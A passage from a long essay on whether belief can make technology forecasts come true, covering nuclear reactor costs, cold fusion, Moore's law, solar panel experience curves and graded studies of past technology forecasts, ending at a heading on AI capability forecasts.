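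Design changes also raised costs. American utilities ordered reactors of many different designs, quickly moved to much larger ones, and often started building before engineers had finished the drawings. France built long series of similar reactors for a single state-owned utility. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared several countries in 2016 and found that costs rose much less in France than in the United States and fell in South Korea, even though the reactors relied on the same nuclear reaction.

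Lost experience is a better explanation for recent projects. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, among the first that American companies had started in over thirty years, opened about seven years late and cost around $35 billion instead of $14 billion. But lost experience does not explain the 1970s, when costs rose while builders were gaining experience. Solar panels, by contrast, became cheaper as factories made more of them.

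Competition from coal and gas lowered the price that nuclear power had to beat, but it did not make concrete or welding more expensive. At the same time, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and so lost the chance to build a settled design repeatedly. The most convincing account is that changing rules and unfinished designs reinforced each other, and high interest rates made every delay more expensive.

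Optimism may have added to the costs. In the mid-1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen reactors at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Other utilities took those prices as evidence that nuclear power was cheap and ordered reactors too. Builders then started dozens of large reactors before anyone had much experience running one that size. As with the British railways, optimism led to more construction and probably made each project less profitable.

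### Fusion in a jar

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved fusion on a laboratory bench. Nuclei repel one another, so fusion normally takes temperatures of many millions of degrees. The chemists had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen, and they believed that the deuterium nuclei inside it were close enough to fuse.

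As their main evidence, Pons and Fleischmann reported more heat than their cells should have given off. A cell running at 5 volts and 1 amp takes in 5 watts of electrical power. About 1.5 watts goes into splitting the water and leaves with the gas, so the cell should give off about 3.5 watts of heat. But if half of the gas turns back into water inside the cell, it releases nearly 0.8 watts, and the experimenter measures more than 20% "excess" heat without any fusion. Explaining Pons and Fleischmann's largest figures would require some other error, such as poor calibration.

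Fusion would also have produced particles that other people could look for. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they make helium-3 and a neutron about half the time, and nearly always tritium and a proton otherwise. Each fusion releases about 3.65 MeV on average, so one watt requires 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which produce about 850 billion neutrons. Anyone working beside a cell producing one watt this way would have received a fatal dose of radiation within hours. Pons and Fleischmann reported about 40,000 neutrons a second, roughly 20 million times too few. Physicists at MIT soon showed that even the gamma-ray signal offered as evidence of those neutrons had the wrong shape.

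Supporters replied that fusion inside palladium might make helium-4 instead, and pass its energy to the metal as heat. Ordinarily, fewer than one in a million fusions make helium-4, and those that do also produce a powerful gamma ray. The palladium would have to make fusion vastly more frequent, change its products and suppress the gamma ray, and nobody has shown how it could do this.

Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. A team at Georgia Tech announced that it had found neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector was responding to heat. Researchers at Caltech, MIT and Harwell in England searched carefully and found neither excess heat nor fusion products. Another group ran detectors beside Pons's own cells for several weeks and saw no sign of fusion. In 1939, by contrast, other laboratories had confirmed fission within a few weeks.

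Cold fusion failed because the heat and neutrons did not appear when other people looked for them. The claim had believers, and the state of Utah put $5 million into research while traders bid up the price of palladium. The believers did nothing that might have defeated the claim, unlike stock traders, who can remove a pattern in share prices by trading on it.

A few researchers kept looking. According to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, a team at the research institute SRI International reported excess heat in the 1990s, but only when it packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold, which is hard to maintain. Earlier attempts might have failed because they never reached the right conditions. Google later spent about $10 million testing such possibilities, as *Google funds cold fusion research* reports. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019) described the results in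 *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*. They found no evidence of the effect but thought it too early to rule cold fusion out entirely, because the most promising conditions needed more work.

Berlinguette's team published another paper in *Nature* in 2025. The researchers fired deuterium at palladium, which causes a little ordinary fusion, and found that loading the metal with more deuterium by electrolysis raised the fusion rate by about 15%. The apparatus consumed 15 watts, and the fusion released about a billionth of a watt. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, the science writer Philip Ball considers the team's approach vindicated. He notes that the team had always argued that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying even if it never fused as Pons and Fleischmann had claimed.

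### What belief can change

A forecast that a new energy source will supply cheap power by 2050 combines three probabilities:

P(cheap power by 2050) = P(it can work) × P(someone builds it by 2050, if it can work) × P(it is cheap, if built)

Suppose the device has a 50% chance of being able to work, a 40% chance of being built in time if it can work, and a 50% chance of being cheap if it is built. The forecast then has a 10% chance of coming true. If investors believe it and their money doubles the chance that someone builds the device in time, the overall chance rises to 20%. Even if they made it certain that someone would build it and that it would be cheap, the overall chance would be only 50%. The chance that cold fusion can work is close to zero, so the other two chances hardly matter.

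The 50% reflects what people know about whether the device can work. Investors cannot change whether it can, but they can pay to find out sooner, as the American government did in Chicago. But the chance that the device will be cheap depends on wages, interest rates, regulators and the price of rival fuels, and belief can affect several of these.

Physics and economics are sometimes hard to separate. Engineers can often make a device work by spending more, for example on purer graphite, so "it can work" may mean only that somebody is prepared to pay for it. The reply's third step therefore holds for what is physically possible, but not for when people build something or what it costs. Strauss's forecast was wrong only about cost. Reed notes that the world had 448 operable power reactors in late 2019, and that their customers' electricity was still metered.

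## Computer chips and solar panels

Chips and solar panels became cheaper as companies made more of them, whereas orders for nuclear power stations did little to make them cheaper. Chip and solar companies invested partly because they expected costs to fall. If that expectation helped lower costs, the forecasts of something new came true partly because companies believed them.

### A forecast becomes a schedule

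In 1965 Gordon Moore, the research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, worked out how many components a factory should put on a chip to make each component as cheaply as possible. Processing a wafer of silicon costs about the same however many components it holds, so adding more lowers the cost of each. But a chip with more components is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, so beyond some number the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated from five data points that the number with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. He expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975, about a thousand times the 1965 figure. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, judges this forecast quite accurate.

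In 1975 Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by about 1980. Engineers had made large gains by fitting components into wasted space, and Moore expected a new type of memory chip to use up nearly all the space that was left. The new memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of ordinary memory chips doubled about every 26 months.

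Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, and doubling every 26 months multiplies it by about 25. Mollick argues that "Moore's law" looks like one accurate prediction only because people kept revising it as the industry changed. Moore's 1975 graph also showed no chips made between 1965 and 1968, when designers were not using the factories' full capabilities. The gap made progress look smoother than it was.

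Moore later doubted that anybody had planned a business around the 1975 version. Planning became more important in the 1980s, when Japanese manufacturers were taking sales from American ones. American companies and the US government set up a research consortium, Sematech. One of its aims, according to *Government as Network Catalyst* (2019), was to continue the miniaturisation that Moore had described. From 1992 the American industry association published a roadmap of what future generations of chips would need, with Moore's law as the baseline. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined the effort in 1998, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates the end of the international roadmap to 2016.

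A shared schedule is useful because a new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals and design software, usually from different companies. Suppose the machine maker plans for 2001, the chemicals supplier for 2002 and the software company for 2004. The chip factory cannot start until 2004, and the machines stand idle for three years. If all three companies plan for 2002, the factory can start that year.

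### Did the forecast cause the progress?

Moore came to see his law as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they would fall behind if they left the curve, he said in a 1996 remark quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The engineer Carver Mead, who named the law, said it was "about human belief" and not a law of physics, according to *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011).

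The rival view is that Moore's law only described progress that learning and demand were already causing. Factories got better at making chips by making more of them, and customers bought almost every memory chip the industry could produce. Denser chips let a company undercut its competitors, so companies had a good reason to hurry whether or not they knew about Moore's law.

The timing supports the rival view. The number of components on a chip doubled every year until 1975, when few people were paying attention to the forecast, and grew more slowly once companies were planning around it. So planning cannot explain why early progress was fast. It could still have prevented a worse slowdown, since each generation was harder to make than the last. Mollick finds that progress became much steadier from the late 1970s, but attributes much of this to foreign competition and to standard products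 and production methods. The steadier progress also began more than a decade before the first roadmap.

Other technologies improved just as quickly. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compiles cost records for dozens of them. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year on average, but hard drives fell by 44% and DNA sequencing by 57%, and neither had a forecast as famous as Moore's. For the pace of chip improvement, the response b was probably positive but modest, and much of the progress would have happened without Moore's forecast.

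### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip full of them ran no hotter than before. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained in 1974 how to achieve this, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses in switching on and off is

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches each second. Suppose engineers divide every length in the transistor by 1.4. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, each has 1.4 times less capacitance, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. If the engineers also divide the voltage by 1.4, V² halves, and so does the power per transistor. Twice as many transistors, each using half the power, give off the same heat as before.

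| Effect of one generation of shrinking | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | unchanged |
| Heat per square millimetre | unchanged | × 2 |

By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor switches on when its voltage passes a threshold. To run it quickly at a lower voltage, engineers also have to lower the threshold, but then more current leaks through when the transistor is off. Each cut of about 0.1 volts in the threshold raises the leakage roughly tenfold, so a cut of 0.3 volts raises it about a thousandfold. By then the insulating layers inside transistors were only a few atoms thick, and current leaked through those too.

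The voltage was stuck at around one volt, so heat per square millimetre would have doubled with every generation if speeds had kept rising. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz processor in 2004, and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip instead of making one run faster. *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016) dates the levelling-off of clock speeds to around 2006. The fastest desktop chips went from 1 gigahertz in 2000 to 3.8 in 2004, but reached only about 6 over the next twenty years.

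The industry had expected much faster clocks, and companies were ready to pay for them, but that expectation could not change how strongly leakage depends on voltage, so the roadmap's projections had to come down. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing because it had not run into the same limit, though continuing the trend became more expensive. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports that in 2022 the technology chief of the chip designer AMD said transistors would keep improving "but they're more expensive".

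### Cheaper with every doubling

Solar panels have improved more slowly than chips, but for longer than most forecasters expected. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Over a much longer period, the price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three, with no lasting trend.

Forecasters often describe this kind of progress with an experience curve, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of making aeroplanes:

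cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−c)

Here a is the cost of the first unit (unrelated to the a in the forecasting model), and c sets how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−c). If a doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−c) is 0.8 and c is about 0.32. Ten doublings multiply cumulative output by 1,024 and reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original.

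The answer depends heavily on the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling. *A key feedback loop* uses 20% for solar power. *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives 25% for silicon panels over forty years and 32% for 2006 to 2020. At 32%, ten doublings reduce the cost to 2% of the original.

Doublings also get harder. An industry that has made one gigawatt of panels needs to make only one more for the next doubling, but an industry that has made 1,000 gigawatts needs to make another 1,000. Costs fall by a steady percentage each year only as long as output grows exponentially.

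### The record of solar forecasts

Official and academic forecasts of solar costs were far too high. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. On average, the teams projected that solar investment costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. At 2.6% a year, costs in 2020 would have been 77% of their 2010 level, but at 15% a year they were down to 20%, so the average projection for 2020 was almost four times the actual cost.

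Even projections that assumed strong climate policies and rapid innovation were too high. Modelling teams call such figures projections, not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions about policy, but that does little to excuse these errors. Way and colleagues blame much of the problem on limits that the teams built into their models. Some models set a minimum price for panels, and real prices then fell below it. The climate researcher Ajay Gambhir offered another reason in Quartz: experts who forecast an 80% fall in ten years risk "getting laughed out of the room".

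Simple extrapolation did better. Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies, pretended to be at some date in the past, and forecast later costs by extending the average yearly change over the previous five years. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a year's random shock to the logarithm of the cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from shocks that build up over time, and the second from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the typical error is about 3K after five years and 10K after twenty. Actual errors were roughly 40% larger because good and bad years tend to come in runs, but they grew with time much as the formula implies. More than about eleven years ahead, costs tended to be somewhat higher than forecast.

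For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes and expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year. They put the chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. Their figures imply a central forecast of about $0.15 a watt for 2030. By late 2024, Chinese factories were already selling panels for around $0.10 a watt.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested the cost ranges forecast by trend models and by experts against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. But both methods' middle forecasts were too high for five of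 the six. Meng and colleagues think new policies and market changes sped up progress beyond the old trend. They also warn against concluding that models always beat experts. The test was small, covering six related technologies over at most ten years.

More recent projections are better but still seem too cautious. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies published since 2020, with more than 150 scenarios. It found that projected investment costs for large American solar farms in 2050 were 30% higher than what such farms already cost.

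Forecasts of solar installations were also too low. The researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted successive projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, against actual installations. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then projected that yearly installations would stay about level. In a column for pv magazine, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer report that even the agency's most ambitious scenario in 2022 showed installations peaking at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. The world installed more than 600 gigawatts in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). Commercial forecasts were too low as well. PV Tech reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 gigawatts to be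 installed in 2021, and later raised this to 160 to 209.

In its 2025 outlook, the IEA again projects that solar installations will stay roughly level under current policies, averaging 540 gigawatts a year to 2035, according to pv magazine. This forecast may prove more accurate than the earlier ones, because many electricity grids are struggling to connect new solar farms and the International Renewable Energy Agency sees solar costs levelling off, as Balkan Green Energy News reports.

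### Orders, factories and prices

The fall in solar panel prices depended on people buying panels while they were still expensive. From 2000, a German law guaranteed owners a rate for twenty years of about 50 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour they produced, several times the ordinary price of electricity. Supporters argued that large orders would make panels cheap. Chinese companies built factories to meet the demand, and panels did become cheap, which encouraged other governments and companies to order more.

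Suppose each doubling of output cuts the cost of solar panels by 20%, and governments order more panels the further they expect costs to fall. If they expect a fall of 20% over the next decade, they order enough panels for one doubling, and costs fall by 20%. If they expect a fall of 67%, they order enough for five doublings, and costs fall by 67%, since 0.8^5 is 0.33. Either forecast comes true if governments believe it. In the linear model, b is 1 between these two forecasts, so there is no single correct forecast.

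The real b must be lower, because panels would have improved somewhat without extra orders. It is hard to measure how much lower, because output grew so steadily. Way and colleagues report that solar generation grew by about 44% a year for thirty years. If cumulative output grew at the same rate and each doubling cut costs by 20%, costs would fall by about 11% a year. A forecaster who ignored output and assumed an 11% annual fall would have got the same answer. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. A good fit to an experience curve therefore does not show that orders caused the fall in cost, especially since low prices also lead to more orders.

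The Second World War offers a better test, because the American government ordered ships and aircraft to fight, not because they were getting cheaper. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found that growing production experience accounted for roughly half of the fall in the cost of military products, and the passage of time for the other half. For solar panels, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. If these estimates are about right, the belief that solar panels would get cheaper was a large part of why they did, since legislators would hardly have paid so much for a technology they expected to stay expensive.

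The IEA's projections had much less influence. If investors had relied on them, the industry would have stopped expanding and the projections would have come true. But a forecast affects an industry only if people who can place orders or build factories believe it, and those people were more optimistic than the agency.

The optimism worked out less well for the manufacturers. In 2024 the world's factories could make nearly twice as many panels as they did, according to SaurEnergy's *1,700 GW of Renewable Projects Stalled Worldwide Due to Grid Constraints*. Prices fell so far that several of China's largest panel makers lost money. As with the British railways, b was positive for the amount built and negative for the profit on it. Some of the latest fall in prices came at shareholders' expense rather than from better production, so prices could rise again if factories close.

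### Why orders did not make reactors cheap

Utilities, governments and manufacturers also believed in nuclear power and ordered hundreds of reactors, but costs rose. One difference is how often builders repeat the same task. A gigawatt of capacity takes about 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels or one large nuclear reactor. With panels of that size, the 2.8 terawatts of solar capacity in place by the end of 2025 would amount to about 7 billion panels, or nearly 33 doublings from the first one. Companies have built fewer than 700 power reactors, which is between nine and ten doublings, and many had different designs. Chip designs also vary, but a factory prints nearly identical transistors by the billion.

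Researchers can use this difference to make forecasts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much builders had to adapt them to each site. Experts judge these traits more reliably than future costs. The researchers then estimated how fast each technology should become cheaper. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, their projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. All three were already well known, so the method has yet to be shown to work on a technology whose costs nobody has seen.

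Chips and solar panels are also two of the most successful technologies on record, and anyone who picks them as examples already knows how they turned out. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. Of the remaining 53, only transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing became cheaper by more than 12% a year. Even the full list of 66 probably overstates how much technologies improve in general, because people are more likely to keep long cost records for products that are improving. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

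An investor in 1970 had no such list. Nuclear power had government support, large manufacturers and a full order book, while solar panels were used mainly to power satellites.

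## A hundred technical forecasts from 1967, graded

An investor in 1970 could at least have read *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Chips and solar panels are examples chosen because they succeeded, but Kahn and Wiener wrote their list before anyone knew the outcomes. The list can therefore help test a claim behind the reply to the sceptics, that novelty claims fail more often in markets than in physical technology. Three nuclear examples cannot settle how often such claims fail.

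### Pocket phones and artificial moons

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the marking. Each expert gave every forecast a mark from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant a baffling prediction. A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. This is fairly strict, since a forecast with seven 2s and one 3 would average 2.125 and not count as accurate.

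About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. The panel gave its best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. It gave its worst marks to human hibernation (listed twice, for short and long periods), cheap defence against ballistic missiles, and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, materials and health. The economist John Kay had noticed the same divide a few years earlier in *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998). He credits Kahn and Wiener with foreseeing fax machines, real-time banking and perhaps even pocket phones. But they also expected personal flying platforms, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light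 cities. Even in computing, they did not foresee how small and cheap processors would become.

Other graders got different totals. Rantanen (2007) called some of the forecasts incredibly accurate but counted only about 20 that had come true by 2000. The futurist Andy Hines tried to grade strictly and counted 49, plus 25 that came close. The score ranges from about 20% to 74%, depending on the grader.

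Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better than 45%. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser infers their confidence from the book's next list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They would have accepted bets on those at odds somewhere between five to one against and five to one on, which correspond to chances between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought each of the hundred more than 83% likely. At least 83 should then have come true, give or take about 4 if the forecasts were independent. They were not independent, since one wrong assumption about energy could make several fail together. But that hardly explains a shortfall of nearly 40, so people can evidently be as overconfident about technology as about mortgages.

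### Other lists and other rules

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. The study checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than others. In 2012, Carie Mullins extended the project to 1,055 forecasts from 300 documents, and again forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion.

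*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the 30% rule to 16 reports, published between 1964 and 2000, that looked at least ten years ahead. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from one of the reports, *The Year 2000*, and 12 succeeded. This time, forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did as well as those for ten. This is partly because the rule gives a ten-year forecast a 6-year window and a thirty-year forecast an 18-year window.

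Mullins's benchmark was a guesser who picks a date between 1 and 36 years ahead for an event that will happen within 59 years. The average guess is 18.5 years ahead, which gives a window of about 11 years, or roughly a fifth of the 59. Mullins's own calculation gives 21%, and the technology forecasts clearly beat it. Mullins concludes that every forecasting method beat guessing, but tested only whether any did significantly worse. Forecasts based on expert opinion scored 17%, so they may have been no better than guesses.

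Kott and Perconti (2018) report the highest marks, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They asked ten US Army scientists to grade 81 forecasts for about 2020, taken from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. A forecast earned full marks if the system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use anywhere in the world, and graders could also give partial credit. The average mark was 0.76, with 0.87 for forecasts about gathering and processing information and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

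| Scoring | Forecasts | Time span | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 1967 to 2000 | Average mark of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | 1 to 20 years | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins, technology only | 128 | 10 to 36 years | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 37% |
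| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 years | Available anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the gap between 76% and the other figures comes from the grading rules. Suppose someone in 1996 forecast a robotic scout vehicle for 2020, and an army started using one in 2005. Kott and Perconti's graders would give the forecast full marks. Under the 30% rule, it would fail because the vehicle arrived before the allowed window of about 2013 to 2027.

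Forecasts about information technology scored better than the others under every one of these grading rules. Kott and Perconti quote Albright's explanation that steady trends in the cost and power of computers were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend them. That fits the cost records that Farmer and Lafond collected, in which a simple trend predicted costs fairly well. If Albright is right, the good scores came from technologies with a long record of steady improvement, and they are weak evidence that anyone can forecast a device that nobody has built yet.

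An older study, Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so a sceptic who always bet on the status quo would have had no clear advantage. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

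### Late or never

Of the 423 forecasts on all subjects in Mullins's main analysis, 152 came true on time, 84 came true too early or too late, and 187 had not come true at all. Mullins set aside another 12 that missed their dates by more than 23 years. About two thirds of the misses were therefore wrong about more than the date. The share may be smaller for technology alone, because many of the 423 forecasts concern population or economic growth, and a forecast of average growth between 1990 and 2000 cannot come true late.

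Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, report that forecasters' dates were too early about as often as they were too late. But this comparison covers only events that have happened. It leaves out the unfulfilled forecasts, whose events will come later than predicted if they happen at all, so forecasters were probably too optimistic overall.

Some of Kahn and Wiener's misses were just too early. In 1998, Kay listed effective weight control and battery-powered cars among the things that had not arrived. Both have since arrived, with drugs such as semaglutide and millions of electric cars. Other forecasts failed because few people wanted the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union each showed that a nuclear explosion can dig a large hole, but a canal dug this way would be radioactive. Human hibernation, also on the list, still does not work. Hines judged that about half of the list's misses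 were close to coming true by 2000, so lateness matters more here than in Mullins's sample.

### How the counts go wrong

Vague forecasts are hard to grade. One on the 1967 list, new techniques for keeping physically fit, divided Albright's panel. Other forecasts predicted things that already existed. Mullins found a 1964 report predicting that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

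Excluding the unclear cases can bias the success rate. Mullins started with 761 usable forecasts but could establish the outcome of only 435. The overall success rate would be 20% if all the others had failed and 63% if they had all succeeded. The true rate is probably closer to 20%, since an invention that works leaves more evidence than one that never appears.

Lenient grading is easiest to see when forecasters grade their own work. Hines reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67%, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%, with only 3% wrong. Kott and Perconti's graders were independent of the forecasters, but the 81 forecasts included some that nearly contradicted each other. One said aircraft would carry high-power lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another said laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. The set was therefore likely to score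 about half on laser weapons, whatever happened.

Kott and Perconti also use a looser measure, which counts a forecast as correct if the technology has advanced significantly and is still an active area of research investment. By this measure, 72 of the 81 forecasts (89%) succeeded. An army that believes a forecast and funds the research can make the forecast count as a success even if the weapon never works, so the response b is positive almost by definition. It may also be positive on the stricter measure, because some of the forecasts came from an Army planning project, and the military could fund what its own officers had predicted.

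Fame can bias a sample in either direction. Journalists celebrated a 1964 essay by Isaac Asimov in 2014 because so much of it had come true, and nobody celebrated the essays that were wrong. Hines (2009), in *How accurate are your forecasts*, complains about people who recall the one prediction that worked and leave out dozens that did not. Lists of embarrassing predictions have the opposite bias. One in Scientific American includes a US communications commissioner's 1961 prediction that satellites had practically no chance of improving American telephone or television service. *The Year 2000* is a fairer choice than predictions picked for being right or wrong, because it was famous before anyone could grade it. Still, it shows only what prominent futurists expected, and the failed forecasts of obscure ones are mostly lost.

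None of these scores counts inventions that forecasters failed to foresee. Someone who makes five predictions, all correct, but misses the five most important inventions of the period scores 100%. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious weakness of their own study.

### Templeton's one in five

In finance, people often quote the fund manager John Templeton, who supposedly said that those who claim things are different are right 20% of the time. The figure comes from an article by Anise Wallace in The New York Times of 11 October 1987, which Marks (2019) quotes at length in *This Time It's Different*. Wallace paraphrases Templeton as conceding the figure, but doesn't list the claims or give a rule for deciding which were right. American share prices fell by 22% in a day eight days after the article appeared, which must have helped people remember it.

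The 20% is therefore an experienced investor's impression and cannot serve as a base rate. Marks has since guessed that technology has made the share much higher today, in a passage reproduced by the investment blog The Irrelevant Investor, but that is also an impression.

*Will It Be Different This Time?* (Marks, 1996), an earlier memo, is more useful because it recorded optimistic claims before anyone knew how they would turn out. The chairman of the oil company Amoco saw no reason why the American recovery could not last until the turn of the century. It lasted until March 2001, when the next recession began. Of 53 leading economists, 51 predicted growth of at least 1.5% for the following year, and the economy grew by more than 4%. But the broadest claim it recorded, that the business cycle had been tamed, was wrong.

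Marks also mentions arguments that high share prices were not dangerous. These are harder to grade because they have no deadline. The Dow Jones index stood at 6,547 that day, passed 11,700 in January 2000 and was back at 6,547 on 9 March 2009. Someone grading the arguments in 2000 would have called the optimists right, but by March 2009 an investor in the index would have gained only dividends in twelve years.

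### What a fair comparison would need

The 45% for Kahn and Wiener's list is not directly comparable with the figures from earlier sections, because they count different things. Reinhart and Rogoff counted crises, and a list of crises leaves out every reassuring claim that proved right. Goetzmann and colleagues counted booms in share prices, whether or not anyone had claimed a new era. Only the technology studies counted forecasts. A banking crisis in 4% of country-years does not mean that 96% of claims about safe banks were right, and one reversal for every ten doublings of a stock market does not mean that 90% of optimists were right.

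Mullins at least graded economic and technological forecasts by the same rule. Of the 91 forecasts about the economy, 17 succeeded, or 19%, about half the rate for technology. The gap fits the view that novelty claims fare worse in economic life, but it is weak evidence about markets. The forecasts came mostly from scenarios and models by bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations, and concerned things like output and income. Traders cannot remove a country's economic growth the way they remove a pattern in share prices. A forecast of 3.5% growth also has to come close to that number, whereas a forecast that some device will exist can come true in many ways.

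To compare the two fields fairly, researchers would first sample dated claims from both without knowing the outcomes. For example, they could pick random issues of newspapers and trade journals from 1960 to 2000 and collect every claim that something new had made past experience irrelevant, as long as it named an event and a deadline. The same graders would then apply the same rule to every claim.

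They would also have to allow for how likely each event had seemed at the time. Suppose 60% of the financial claims came true, but a simple rule based on past frequencies would have given them a 70% chance. Suppose also that 45% of the technology claims came true, when the same kind of rule would have given them a 30% chance. The financial forecasters were right more often, but only the technology forecasters did better than the rule. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations were, so it is hard to know how impressive 45 correct forecasts are.

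Researchers would need about 370 independent claims from each field to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 45% and 35%. They would need more if many of the claims came from the same boom, or if many of the inventions depended on the same advance in chips.

Until someone does this work, it is unproven that claims of novelty fail more often in markets than in physical technology. The graded lists do show that the failure rate in physical technology is high. Outside computing, at least half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely had not arrived after 33 years, even though no trader had an interest in stopping them.

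## AI capability forecasts and the investment behind them

Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts were about computing, where they could extend trends that were already visible. AI developers also extend a visible trend to forecast how much better larger models will be, and investors have invested heavily based on those forecasts. But the claim that AI systems will reach a given ability is separate from the claim that AI companies are worth their price, and news in late 2026 supported the first claim while weakening the second.

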